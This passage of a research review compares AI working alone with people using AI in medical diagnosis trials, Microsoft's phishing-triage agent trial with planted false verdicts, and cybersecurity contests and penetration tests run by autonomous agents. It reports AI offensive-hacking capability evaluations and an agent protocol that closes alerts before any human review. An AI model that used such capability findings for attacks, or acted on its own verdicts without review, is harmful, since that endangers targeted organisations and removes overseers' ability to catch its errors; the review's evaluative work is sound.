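| Treatment decisions | GPT-4, November 2023 to April 2024 | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| Diagnosis, AI answers first | Custom GPT-4, December 2024 to January 2025 | 75% (first answers of the AI-second group) | 85% | 87% |
| Diagnosis, AI answers second | Custom GPT-4, December 2024 to January 2025 | 75% (same physicians' first answers) | 82% | 87% |
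| Rheumatology, leading diagnosis correct | Prof. Valmed, published 2026 | 35.0% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Microsoft, *New England Journal* cases | MAI-DxO, published October 2026 | 36% with references, 22% without | Missing | 83% |

### The argument for care without a doctor

The *JAMA* essay disputes a view that most medical organisations share. The American Medical Association prefers the phrase "augmented intelligence", and the American College of Physicians wants AI to stay in a supporting role. The physician Robert Wachter predicts in the book *A Giant Leap* that the best care will come from doctors with AI, and that care from AI alone will be medicine's "economy class".

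Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues (2026), in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, reverse that ranking for what they call cognitive tasks: getting relevant information from the patient, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. They argue that AI already rivals or outperforms physicians at all five, and that the gap will widen as AI improves and doctors who rely on it lose their skills. They also argue that once AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it also outperforms the two together, and that a human who steps in to correct its errors is "likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance".

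They expect autonomous AI to be ready for some real medical work by 2030. epocrates notes that insurers have no way to pay for care delivered without a clinician, and liability rules assume a human supervisor. In an interview with Chief Healthcare Executive (2026), Emanuel said that refusing to accept AI's growing role delays the discussion of how to use and pay for it.

Two of the essay's four authors have a commercial interest in the question. EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* notes that Vinod Khosla is a venture capitalist and Neal Khosla runs a health technology company. The American Medical Association represents the doctors whom the essay proposes to remove from these tasks.

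The association's chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios that "as it is today, physicians have to be in the loop" (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026). He asked whether anyone with chest pain would really want a language model to treat them in an emergency room. The association also argues that doctors supply human connection, clinical judgement and responsible oversight of the technology.

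Wachter, who answered the essay in *On Straw Men and Doormen*, is not sceptical of AI. In a KevinMD interview, *Gradually then suddenly* (2026), Wachter called it the first technology to challenge what it means to be a patient, a doctor or a nurse. Some physicians reacted angrily. The physician Vinay Prasad, who described that reaction, was surprised that anyone would deny that AI alone might come to outperform doctors using it.

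### What the trials support

Test scores so far provide little support for Wachter's ranking. In the table's physician trials, when the AI alone was better than the doctors alone, doctors working with the AI never clearly outperformed it. The only human-AI pairs that clearly did so were the medical students in Roemer's study.

The evidence for the essay's stronger claim, that a doctor makes the AI's results worse, is weaker than the wording suggests. GPT-4 alone had the highest average score in all three of the essay's trials, but physicians using it scored much lower only in 2024. The trials used just 11 different cases in total, because two of them shared the same six. When physicians read the AI's analysis before answering, the estimated loss was 2 points, too small to distinguish from chance. Roemer's students are an exception to any general rule that people make a model's results worse.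 Emanuel and colleagues also base their case on other evidence, including a review of work on medical AI published since January 2024.

The break-even arithmetic supports their forecast better than the trials do, since a doctor who keeps overriding an increasingly accurate AI at the same rate will eventually lower its score. But ALLIANCE shows that doctors could instead accept nearly all of the AI's answers, so that they neither introduce errors nor correct them, and the pair scores about the same as the AI alone. The doctor's review then adds cost without improving accuracy, which is an argument against that kind of review, though a different one from the essay's.

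Of the five tasks, diagnosis also has the most support. On treatment decisions, GPT-4 scored 7.3 points higher than unassisted physicians, a difference that chance could explain. None of the trials in the table followed a patient with a chronic disease over months or lasted long enough to test whether doctors lose their skills.

Whyte's chest-pain question overlooks that the essay's claim covers only cognitive tasks, whereas someone with chest pain may need an examination and a procedure. Whyte was also talking about medicine today, while the essay dates the change to around 2030, so both could be right. The three trials that compare assisted physicians with GPT-4 alone can't show what will happen by then, because many later models have surpassed GPT-4. The Microsoft study used much newer models but didn't measure how physicians performed with their help.

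### Simulated patients

The most common objection to this evidence is that nearly all of it comes from simulations. Dominic King, who leads Microsoft's health unit, raises a similar objection to older tests, telling Lapid that "no patient ever came to see me with a nice summary". MAI-DxO does have to request its information, but it requests it from a language model with a complete case file, and real clinicians had already gathered the information in that file. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish what would happen to patients.

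Some of the evidence comes from real emergency department cases, which Brodeur and colleagues included in their *Science* study of o1-preview. The model outperformed physicians on those cases too. Even so, epocrates' summary, *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026), advises doctors to treat such models as aids until someone tests them prospectively, on patients as they arrive.

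The objection matters most for estimating what a doctor adds to an AI. In a written case, the doctor and the AI have the same information, so the doctor can't catch a mistake by noticing that the patient looks much sicker than the notes suggest, or by learning from a relative that the patient stopped taking a drug. Those are some of the most likely ways for a doctor to correct an AI. Because the trials' design rules them out, the trials probably understate what a doctor with AI could achieve in a clinic.

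A doctor working with an AI could also do worse in a clinic than in these trials. Physicians in the trials by Goh's and Everett's groups had an hour free of other patients and were told to put quality ahead of speed. A doctor approving an AI's suggestions between appointments has neither that time nor those instructions, and may work more like the ALLIANCE physicians, who finished each case in about a minute and a half and ended up too confident.

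Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, draws a related caution from quality improvement in medicine, which traditionally judges care by its structure, processes and outcomes. The trials measured only one part of the process, the written reasoning, so they cannot show whether patients live longer or have fewer complications when a doctor reviews the AI's decision. Microsoft's next study, with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, will involve real patients and test whether the system can sort people in emergency department waiting rooms by how urgently they need care.

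## Security analysts sorting reported phishing emails: Microsoft's 2025 trial

Microsoft's trial of an AI tool for security analysts comes closer to a full comparison than its diagnostic study, which didn't measure doctors using the system. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports how well analysts sorted suspicious emails with and without the tool, in enough detail to calculate how the tool would have scored alone. By that calculation, the tool alone would have scored slightly higher than the analysts using it, though the paper doesn't make this comparison.

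Phishing emails trick people into giving away a password or opening a harmful file. Many companies ask employees to report suspicious messages, and a large company may receive hundreds or thousands of reports a week. Analysts in its security operations centre, the team that watches for attacks, then look for the real threats. In Bono's random sample of reports, only about 12% were malicious.

The tool, the Security Copilot Phishing Triage Agent, classifies each reported email as malicious or non-malicious and writes a short explanation. Bono tested it before its general release, which Pinkston (2025) announced in *Microsoft Ignite 2025* on 18 November 2025. Bono's paper doesn't name the language model behind the agent, so its results describe the product only as it was when tested.

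### Planting errors in the agent's verdicts

Bono started with 93 randomly selected emails that Microsoft employees had reported. Expert graders and security researchers found 11 malicious and 82 harmless. The agent had given the right verdict on all 93, which left no way to see whether analysts would catch its mistakes, so Bono created some. Bono made second versions of ten malicious emails, each with a false "non-malicious" verdict and an explanation taken from a similar harmless message. A fake Microsoft 365 notice, for example, got the explanation for a genuine one. Five harmless emails got a false "malicious" verdict in much the same way.

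Each analyst sorted a queue of 25 emails:

- four malicious emails that the agent had flagged
- one harmless email with a planted "malicious" verdict
- 19 harmless emails that the agent had cleared
- one malicious email with a planted "non-malicious" verdict

Bono randomly assigned 167 professional analysts to three groups. The 52 in the Control group worked through their emails in random order and saw nothing from the agent. The 56 in the Aware group saw the five flagged emails first and saw the agent's verdict and explanation for every email. The 59 in the Blind group saw the emails in the same order but didn't know that an AI had arranged them.

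Aware analysts also learned in advance that the agent's malicious verdicts were right about 80% of the time and its non-malicious verdicts about 95% of the time. Both figures exactly matched the agent's accuracy on the queue (four of five and 19 of 20).

Analysts earned four points for each malicious email they caught and one for each harmless email they cleared, because a missed attack does much more harm than a false alarm. Their pay depended on points and speed, and ranged from $35 to $85 for anyone who worked in good faith.

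In live use, the agent closes the reports it judges harmless, and analysts review only the ones it flags. Bono calls this the "resolve-benign" protocol. In the trial, the Aware analysts judged all 25 emails. Bono then calculated the resolve-benign result by combining their decisions on the five flagged emails with the agent's verdicts on the other 20. This gives results for both kinds of review from the same analysts, but none of them worked under the resolve-benign protocol, and someone who sees only flagged emails all day might judge them differently.

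### The headline gains

Precision is the share of flagged emails that are malicious. Recall is the share of malicious emails that the reviewer flags. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 falls sharply when either precision or recall is low. With the planted errors, the agent flagged five emails, including four of the five malicious ones in the queue. The agent's precision, recall and F1 were therefore all 0.80.

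Under the resolve-benign rule, Aware analysts found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute of their time as Control analysts. Their F1 score was 77% higher (0.93 against 0.53). Both figures are for the original emails, on which the agent made no mistakes. With the planted errors, the gains fell to 5.0 times and 48%. When Bono also assumed that 20% of reports were malicious, the productivity gain fell to 3.1 times.

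These lower figures are probably a better guide to ordinary use, since the agent's precision and recall were close to 80% in Microsoft's internal measurements on large samples. Its perfect record on the original emails may be partly luck. An agent that catches 80% of malicious emails would catch 11 out of 11 randomly chosen ones about 9% of the time.

Most of the productivity gain comes from the agent filtering out reports that aren't real threats. In the original sample, an unassisted analyst had to read eight or nine reports to find one real threat. When the agent makes no mistakes, every report it passes on is a real threat. The gain was less than eightfold mainly because Aware analysts spent longer on each malicious email. Using the Blind group to separate the two effects, Bono attributes 83% of the gain to filtering and 17% to analysts seeing the agent's verdicts and explanations. The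 measure can't be applied to the agent working alone, because it then uses no analyst minutes.

Microsoft's *Agents built into your workflow* (2025) cites the trial as showing that analysts detected malicious emails "up to 550% faster", which fairly restates 6.5 times as many per minute. At the 2026 RSA security conference, however, Microsoft (2026) presented this rate as a count, writing that analysts with the agent "identified 6.5 times more malicious emails". That is impossible for a fixed set of emails, because control analysts already caught 79% of the malicious ones, so a perfect sorter could find only about 1.3 times as many. Microsoft also credited "independent" randomised studies, but Bono works for Microsoft. A second post from Microsoft (2026) attributes the 6.5 figure to the agent itself, compared with people working alone.

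### What review did to precision and recall

On the original emails, the agent alone had a recall of 1.00 and raised no false alarms, so review could only make the results worse. Analysts reviewing its flags dismissed 12% of the real phishing emails it had flagged, which lowered recall to 0.88. Their precision was bound to be 1.00, because under the resolve-benign rule an analyst can raise a false alarm only by confirming one of the agent's.

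The analysts rejected 46% of the planted false alarms, which helped raise precision from the agent's 0.80 to 0.88. They also rejected 12% of the real phishing emails, which cut recall from 0.80 to 0.70. F1 fell from 0.80 to 0.77.

The loss of recall is built into this kind of review. An analyst who sees only flagged emails can't recover one that the agent missed, so

recall after review = agent's recall × share of its correct flags that the analyst confirms

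which here is 0.80 × 0.88 = 0.70. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* shows the same trade-off in a simulation. In *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026), a set of automated defences detects 98.4% of attacks before any review, and the simulated analysts recognise 90% of the real attacks they look at. As the analysts' capacity grows from 12% of alerts to all of them, the false-alarm rate falls from 12.6% to 0.7%, but detection also falls, from 97.1% to 88.5%. The second fall follows directly from the assumed 90%. Bono's trial supplies a measured figure for the same quantity, and at 88% it is close to the assumption.

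Bono instead compares the Aware group's recall with the Control group's and finds no statistically significant difference (0.70 against 0.79). Adjusting for experience shrinks the gap to 4 points, because the Aware group had the fewest beginners. Beginners' recall was 8 to 9 points higher than others', perhaps because junior staff sort more phishing reports in their daily work. One of the trial's stated questions was whether recall would stay within about 3 points of manual work. The adjusted gap of 4 points is just outside that range, and its p-value of 0.497 implies a margin of error of roughly 12 points either way, so the trial is too small to rule out a substantial loss of protection.

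### Scoring the agent under the trial's own rules

Bono doesn't report how many points the agent alone would have earned, so the totals below are calculated here from the published accuracy rates for each type of email. Each entry multiplies the points available for one type of email by the share of those emails sorted correctly.

| Emails in the queue | Points on offer | Agent alone | Resolve-benign | Assisted review of everything | Unassisted |
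|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 malicious, flagged | 16 | 16.00 | 16 × 0.88 = 14.08 | 16 × 0.88 = 14.08 | 16 × 0.82 = 13.12 |
| 1 harmless, flagged by mistake | 1 | 0 | 1 × 0.46 = 0.46 | 1 × 0.46 = 0.46 | 1 × 0.52 = 0.52 |
| 19 harmless, cleared | 19 | 19.00 | 19.00 | 19 × 0.86 = 16.34 | 19 × 0.65 = 12.35 |
| 1 malicious, cleared by mistake | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 × 0.54 = 2.16 | 4 × 0.83 = 3.32 |
| **Total** | **40** | **35.0** | **33.5** | **33.0** | **29.3** |

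The agent raised the analysts' scores by about 4 points, but they still scored lower than the agent alone under either kind of review. The reported times make sense only as minutes, though Bono labels them as seconds. A full queue took Aware analysts 50.5 minutes and Control analysts 56.9. On that reading, reviewing the five flagged emails took about a quarter of an hour and lowered the score by 1.5 points. Reviewing the other 20 took more than half an hour and lowered it by another half a point.

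To match the agent under the resolve-benign rule, the analysts would have had to confirm about 97% of the real phishing emails instead of 88%. Bono reports no statistical test of this gap, which is small enough to treat with caution. The half-point difference between the two kinds of review is too small to mean much. The agent's 35 points also result from the study's design, since Bono decided how many errors to plant.

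The ranking also depends on the scoring weights. If catching a phishing email earned more than about five points instead of four, assisted review of everything would score higher than resolve-benign. To outscore the agent, a catch would have to be worth about 37 points on these figures. Assisted analysts who reviewed everything caught an average of 4.06 of the five malicious emails, compared with the agent's four, but they raised about three false alarms to the agent's one. A serious breach could justify a weight of 37, but a difference of 0.06 emails is far too small for the trial to establish.

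If every email counts equally, the break-even rule from the electrocardiogram and X-ray studies can be applied to this trial. The agent was right on 23 of 25 emails, or 92%. Assisted analysts who reviewed every email corrected one of its two errors on average, a higher share than the electrocardiogram readers corrected. They would have matched the agent's accuracy if they had wrongly overturned about 4% of its correct verdicts, but they overturned 14%, or roughly three emails per queue.

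*Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (Bono, Cheng and Lozano, 2025) reports a companion trial with 162 identity administrators, who manage the rules for signing in to company systems. The trial gave half of them an agent that suggests changes to those rules. Total accuracy was 48% higher with the agent. On the hardest task, spotting missing security policies, the average F1 score was 0.46 with the agent and 0.15 without it. But the paper doesn't give a score for the agent's suggestions alone, so readers can't tell whether the administrators improved on them or would have done better by accepting them unchanged.

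### Analysts trusted the agent when it cleared an email

Aware analysts missed 46% of the planted malicious emails that the agent appeared to have cleared, while Control analysts missed 17% of the same kind of email. Each analyst saw only one such email, so the percentages represent about 26 misses among 56 Aware analysts and about nine among 52 Control analysts. The difference is still too large to put down to chance (p = 0.001).

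The two groups handled flagged emails similarly. Aware analysts confirmed 88% of the real phishing emails, and Control analysts confirmed 82%. Aware analysts accepted 54% of the planted false alarms, and Control analysts accepted 48%. Neither difference was statistically significant, and Bono reasonably concludes that analysts did not automatically accept the agent's verdicts that emails were malicious.

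Aware analysts spent 53% more time on each malicious email than Control analysts, which Bono also cites as a sign of careful work. This is weaker evidence, because Aware analysts met nearly all of their malicious emails at the start of the queue, when they were still getting used to the task, while Control analysts met them at random points. The Blind group had the same order as the Aware group, so its times could have shown how much the order mattered, but Bono reports times only for Aware and Control.

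A "non-malicious" verdict made analysts less suspicious of both harmless and malicious emails. Among harmless emails that the agent had cleared, Control analysts wrongly flagged 35% and Aware analysts 14%. A measure called d-prime captures how well people distinguish two things, separately from how readily they flag them. Calculated from these rates, it is about 1.3 for Control and 1.2 for Aware. The verdicts and explanations apparently changed how readily analysts flagged emails but did not make them better at telling phishing from ordinary mail.

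This over-reliance raised their scores. On the 20 cleared emails, Control analysts would average 15.7 points and Aware analysts 18.5, while anyone who accepted all 20 verdicts without looking would score 19. An analyst who knows that 95% of these verdicts are right, and whose pay depends partly on speed, has good reason to agree with most of them.

Bono takes the pattern as support for the resolve-benign rule, since people add little by checking emails that they will mostly let through. That seems right for average scores, but the same reasoning also counts against reviewing the flagged emails, where review lost more points in less time. Somebody still has to look at flagged reports to investigate the attack and respond to it.

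Average scores also don't account for attackers adapting. If an attacker learned to write emails that the agent clears, no analyst would see them under the resolve-benign rule. If these emails were as recognisable as the ones in the trial, analysts reviewing every report with the agent would catch about half of them, and analysts working without it would catch 83%. A defender who expects attackers to adapt might therefore prefer some human review of cleared reports, even if it lowers the average score.

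### What Microsoft tells its customers

Microsoft has renamed the tool the Security Alert Triage Agent and begun extending it to alerts about user accounts and cloud systems. Microsoft's documentation describes the same rule that Bono analysed, under which the agent resolves alerts it judges to be false alarms and leaves malicious ones open for an analyst.

That is hard to reconcile with other guidance, in which Microsoft says all classifications should be "reviewed by a qualified analyst before action is taken" and warns analysts about accepting incorrect output. An agent that closes a report by itself acts before anyone reviews it. Customers who followed the guidance and had analysts check the cleared reports might also get less protection than they expected, because Aware analysts missed nearly half of the planted phishing emails among those reports.

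People can easily reverse the agent's changes to an alert's status, as Microsoft also points out, but only after someone notices a mistake. The resolve-benign rule removes the person most likely to notice it from the process.

### Artificial errors and outside analysts

Microsoft sells the product it tested in this trial, though Bono published the figures needed for the less flattering comparison. The evidence on malicious emails, which matters most, is thin because it rests on 11 emails from one company, and the 46% miss rate comes from versions of ten of them. Bono also removed 13 responses that scored below 40%, on the grounds that this was worse than guessing. Including them would probably have lowered the analysts' scores without changing the agent's.

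The planted errors are a more serious problem. The real agent had recognised every malicious email in the trial, so the planted misses were ordinary phishing emails with false labels, and Control analysts caught 83% of them. The emails that the agent really misses are probably better disguised, and people may find them harder too. The borrowed explanations may also have been less persuasive than ones the agent had written for those emails, though Bono checked them for obvious conflicts. Both differences suggest that analysts would correct fewer of the agent's real misses than of the planted ones.

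However, the analysts were at a disadvantage because they came from outside Microsoft and couldn't draw on knowledge of the company when judging emails its employees had reported. In an example from Microsoft's advice on the agent, an analyst tells the agent that emails from a particular domain come from the firm's human-resources training vendor and are not phishing. An in-house analyst would recognise that sender at once. The outsiders had to judge from the emails' contents, which may help explain why Control analysts flagged so many harmless messages.

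Fieldwork suggests that this knowledge matters. In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) report on 14 months in a university's security operations centre, where two of the researchers worked as analysts. They found that sorting alerts required knowledge of the organisation's systems, its users and recurring patterns. They therefore built an AI companion that gathers evidence and drafts a report but leaves the decision to the analyst, even when the alert looks harmless.

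Analysts reused the companion's output in their closing reports in more than 90% of cases, and its heaviest users saved an estimated 30% to 50% of their time. Reuse doesn't establish accuracy, since analysts can copy wrong answers. Banstola and colleagues judged controlled experiments unfeasible in a working centre, so they have no scores for the analysts alone or the companion alone. No one has yet tested whether local knowledge would have helped Bono's analysts outperform the agent.

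## A hacking contest in which an autonomous agent beat most AI-assisted teams

Bono's analysts reviewed verdicts that the agent had already reached. In a capture-the-flag contest, people use AI for longer technical jobs, and a computer marks the answers. The organisers hide a short string of text, the flag, in each challenge. To find it, contestants might have to decrypt a message, search a disk for deleted files or break into a deliberately vulnerable website. Defenders need these skills as well as attackers, because investigating a real break-in involves working out what happened from files and network records.

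Flags are marked automatically, so a contestant can find out whether an AI's flag is right by submitting it. This removes the risk, present in medical diagnosis, that a person will reject the AI's correct answer. If a team with AI scores below the AI alone, the most likely reason is that the team never got the model to the answer.

### Twelve agents and 43 teams

Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, compared human teams with autonomous agents on the same challenges. The researchers, from IBM and William & Mary, held a 24-hour contest with 95 entrants at the university, which is in Virginia. Its 17 challenges were new and worth 7,700 points in total: nine easy ones at 300 points each, six medium at 500 and two hard at 1,000. The published solve rates imply that 43 teams competed.

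Forty-one entrants joined the study, of whom 34 were undergraduates and 17 had never entered such a contest. They could use CTFriend, a chat assistant that the researchers built to record every conversation. It offered three of Anthropic's Claude models (Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1 and Haiku 3.5) and could search a library of reference material, but participants had to submit the flags themselves.

An agent, by contrast, runs commands on a computer, reads the results and decides what to try next, without waiting for a person. The researchers tested four agents: Claude Code, which is Anthropic's general coding tool; the NYU and Cybench agents, which come from academic projects on capture-the-flag challenges; and a proprietary security agent whose developers had finished near the top of an AI contest called NeuroGrid. Each agent worked with each of the three models and had up to three attempts at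 every challenge, with a higher spending limit each time.

| Agent | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.1 | Haiku 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary agent | 4,900 | 4,300 | 1,100 |
| Claude Code | 4,600 | 3,500 | 1,100 |
| NYU agent | 3,000 | 1,400 | 1,100 |
| Cybench agent | 900 | 600 | 300 |

Three of these scores (3,500, 3,000 and 1,400) were calculated from the number of challenges solved at each difficulty. An appendix to the paper lists a best score of 4,300 for the NYU agent, but that doesn't match its solve counts.

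The best score, 4,900, would have placed second among the human teams. Achieving it cost about $95 in model fees. Tang and colleagues say the agent ran for about four hours, which they describe as roughly a fifth of the time the human teams had. But their average times per challenge add up to nearly 15 hours for all 17 challenges, so the four-hour figure may leave out much of the time the agent spent on failures.

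Scores depended on both the model and the agent's design. No agent scored more than 1,100 with Haiku 3.5, while the agents' scores with Sonnet 4.5 ranged from 900 to 4,900. The two most successful agents could install software and type ordinary commands into a terminal, while the other two relied on custom commands or a fixed set of tools. The NYU agent, for instance, failed the web challenges largely because its network tool couldn't maintain an interactive session with a website. Claude Code's scores are slightly inflated because the researchers tried six versions of its prompt and reported the best.

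### Where people did better

Human teams had a higher average solve rate than the agents in only one category, reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code.

| Category | Human teams | All 12 agent-model pairs | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forensics (4 challenges) | 33% | 44% | 75% |
| Cryptography (3) | 47% | 50% | 100% |
| Reverse engineering (3) | 20% | 17% | 67% |
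| Web (2) | 7% | 21% | 100% |
| Other, including coding and hardware (5) | 17% | 28% | 40% |
| All 17 | 25% | 33% | 71% |

These are averages of the solve rates for individual challenges. Tang and colleagues report larger gaps, such as 10.47 points for reverse engineering, because they sum the differences between people and agents across a category instead of averaging them.

The human lead in reverse engineering was therefore only about 3.5 points, over an average that includes some very weak agents. The best agent solved two of the three reverse engineering challenges. People also did much better than the average agent on one cryptography challenge, which 63% of teams solved but only four of the 12 agent-model pairs did. The best agent was among those four. It failed only two challenges that any human team solved, each solved by just one team, and nobody solved another three.

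### What participants asked the assistant

Tang and colleagues blame the way people used the assistant more than the models. They base this on 2,299 messages in 168 conversations from 38 participants.

Before the contest, 80% of participants expected to work with the AI by trial and error. In practice they most often pasted in the whole challenge with an instruction such as "solve this". Weaker teams handed over larger and vaguer tasks as the contest went on. Stronger teams also tried delegating whole challenges early, perhaps to collect the easy points, but later tended to break the harder ones into smaller jobs.

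The context participants gave the assistant seems to have mattered more. Skilled participants told it what they suspected, what they had tried and which error messages they had seen. One high-scoring team pointed out that a server's replies seemed to be deliberately delayed. Novices often gave the assistant little beyond the challenge text, then spent a long time pursuing a bad idea. On tasks with a clear outcome, participants with more AI experience succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 27% for those with less.

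Some of the weakest teams kept asking the AI for the answer. Among these teams, 23% of requests to solve a whole challenge led to another request to solve the same one. The researchers call this "answer shopping" and compare it to playing a slot machine. They report that it worked only 13% of the time, but an appendix defines that figure as the share of cases that ended in failure, so it's unclear how often the tactic worked.

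The participants mostly blamed the AI, complaining of flawed reasoning, invented facts and code that didn't work. After the contest, they expected less of it. Their complaints had some basis, since the logs contain 214 logic errors and 182 fabrications by the assistant. Better prompts might have prevented some of these errors, but the logs can't show how many.

They also can't show how much poor prompting hurt the teams' performance. One researcher classified all the conversations, and participants rated their own experience. People who had often used AI on security problems may also have been more persistent or known more about security. As in the 2024 diagnostic trial, nobody assigned participants to different ways of prompting, so the gap between 62% and 27% isn't an estimate of what training would achieve.

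### Whether it was the same AI

Tang and colleagues write that the agents used the same models that participants could use through CTFriend. The dates raise some doubt about this for the most important model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The contest was almost certainly TribeCTF 2025. William & Mary's *Code, Crack, Conquer* (2025) describes that event as having just under 100 participants and says two of the paper's authors studied how people used AI there. The university's *Tribe Cyber* page dates it to 27 and 28 September 2025. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September, according to Epoch AI's *Claude Sonnet 4.5*.

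The researchers may have had early access to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Willison (2025), in *Claude Sonnet 4.5 is probably the "best coding model in the world"*, describes using a preview that weekend. If they didn't have access, the fairer comparison is with Opus 4.1, with which the proprietary agent scored 4,300. That score would still have placed fifth, so the release date can't explain the result. The proprietary agent's runs must also have come after the contest, because the researchers recruited its developers after NeuroGrid in November.

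The difference in tools is more serious. Participants typically ran the commands CTFriend suggested and pasted back the output, with a median gap of 23 seconds, and they rejected fewer than 1% of them. The person who wrote the challenges reviewed some of the logs and thought these participants were acting as little more than an interface between the AI and the computer. An agent's software does that job automatically. The agent also keeps going until it finds a flag or exhausts its budget, and it tries every challenge, whereas a team that never tried a challenge counts as having failed it.

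The contest compared people using a chat assistant with agents that had better tools and no people, so it can't separate the effect of removing the person from the effect of adding the tools. The spread in the agents' scores suggests that the tools account for a lot. Cybench's agent, running Sonnet 4.5 without human involvement, solved three challenges, while the average human team solved about four.

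RAND, a research organisation, has a similar pair of results. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reported a trial in which chatbots from August 2025 produced no statistically significant uplift, and participants almost never solved the harder challenges in the eight hours they had. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) returned to those challenges with Claude Code, which solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with simple prompts and someone on hand to deal with hung processes. Claude Code was running newer models, Sonnet and Opus 4.6, so both the tools and the model had changed.

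### Which teams had AI help

The human scoreboard includes teams that used CTFriend, teams that used other AI tools and possibly teams that used none. More than half of the entrants weren't in the study. Study participants could also use any other AI platforms they preferred, according to William & Mary, but the logs cover only CTFriend.

Even so, the best agent beat most of the teams that used the assistant, CTFriend. TribeCTF allowed up to four people per team, so the 38 participants with CTFriend chat logs must have come from at least ten teams. Only one team outscored the agent, so the agent beat at least nine of those teams.

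The contest has no score for people working without AI, so CTFriend may still have helped its users, especially those new to such contests. Some participants with little knowledge of security said it helped them solve challenges they couldn't have attempted alone. The 2026 event included a separate competition without AI tools, according to William & Mary.

### A few hints from a person

Tang and colleagues then asked the developers of the best agent to retry the five challenges it had failed, this time with a person watching and occasionally stepping in. They solved two more, which raised the agent's score from 4,900 to 5,700, higher than any human team's.

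One of the two was a reverse-engineering challenge that only one human team had solved. The program needed to open a window, which the agent's text-only environment couldn't display, and the agent had used up its budget trying to make it run. A person with reverse-engineering experience told it to study the code instead, supplied a file that a firewall had blocked, and later suggested that it search the code more widely, but the agent did the rest of the work. Better software might have made two of these three interventions unnecessary, because they dealt with obstacles in the agent's environment, though recognising that the agent was stuck still took judgement.

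The follow-up was the contest's closest thing to a fair test of what a person adds, because the agent kept its tools. The person helped, and people with AI also got further than the AI alone in a penetration-testing study. But the follow-up score could not fall, because the agent kept its 12 solved challenges and the person worked only on the five it had failed. Someone supervising the agent from the start might have interrupted it when it was on the right track.

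The helpers also knew the agent far better than a typical user, and another unaided attempt might have solved one of the challenges by luck. To isolate the value of the hints, the researchers would have had to rerun all 17 challenges with and without them, at equal cost. Nobody measured how the developers would have scored alone, so the score of 5,700 doesn't establish complementarity.

*AI In Cybersecurity Education* (Xi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar ranking from a contest that New York University helped to run in 2025. All the teams used language models on the same 16 challenges. The 17 teams that ran the tools themselves and consulted a model solved 2.7 challenges on average, the two that built autonomous agents solved 5.5, and the three that combined an agent with human direction solved 7.7. In reverse engineering, the autonomous agents solved nothing, while the combined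 teams solved 44% of the challenges on average. This fits the idea that people help most when they direct an agent instead of running the tools themselves. The evidence is weak, though, because the two agent groups had only five teams between them. Teams also chose their own methods, and those able to build and direct an agent were probably more skilled to begin with.

### Stronger opponents and newer models

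The agent's second place in a campus contest is weak evidence of how it would fare against professionals. NeuroGrid, the contest in which its developers had done well, had a much larger field. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* counts 958 human-only teams and 120 AI teams that attempted at least one of NeuroGrid's 36 challenges. People oversaw the AI teams, so they weren't strictly AI alone. Across the whole field, the AI teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of the human teams, but among the top 5% the ratio fell to 1.7. Pogorelec (2026), *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*, notes that the best human team solved all 36 challenges and the best AI team solved 32.

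An agent can outscore most people with a chat assistant and still lose to the best people, and other contests follow the same pattern. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) describes one in which most AI teams beat most human teams and the best AI team placed in the top 5%. But in another contest, with 62 challenges, the better of two agents solved 20 and came 859th. Yoo (2026), writing in Korean for Newsway, reports that an AI entrant placed 18th in the general division at the July 2026 finals of Codegate, a major South Korean contest.

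It is unclear how long that will last. When Sonnet 4.5 came out, it ranked second among the models that Epoch AI tracked, and it now ranks 83rd. Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra have beaten the hardest simulated network that the UK's AI Security Institute had built to test AI hackers.

Strong human teams have also stopped relying on chat alone. Pogorelec reports that 17 of the top 25 teams used agents in a 2026 contest run by Hack The Box, the company behind NeuroGrid. The company's figures don't show how much of those teams' success came from the agents and how much from the skill they already had.

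## A penetration test in which people with AI went further than the AI alone

An organisation hires penetration testers to attack its own network and report the weaknesses they find. Unlike contestants in a capture-the-flag event, who know that each challenge has an answer and find out at once whether they have it, testers can't assume that a lead will end in a weakness, and they get no immediate confirmation when one does. They have to choose which leads to follow, decide when to abandon one, and judge whether their evidence proves a weakness. They must also stay within the scope, the list of systems the client has authorised them to attack.

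In *Beyond Automation* (2026), Yu, Zhang and colleagues had 40 testers attack a simulated company network, half of them with AI, and also ran the AI by itself. The AI alone scored higher than the average tester who used it, but most testers who used it got past the outer edge of the network, which the AI alone never did.

### Eight hours against a simulated company

The researchers paired people with similar testing experience and randomly chose one member of each pair to use Claude Code. The other could not use any language model. Claude Code, the coding agent that also competed in the campus contest, ran here on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a Chinese model, instead of one of Anthropic's.

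Everyone had eight hours and a separate copy of the same network. They started with one network address and the scope of the test, and had to discover the rest. Only the outermost zone, which holds a company's public-facing services, was reachable from outside. The office, operations and core zones lay behind a firewall, so a tester had to gain control of something in the outer zone and work inward. The researchers also ran Claude Code once without a person, with the same model, scope and testing budget.

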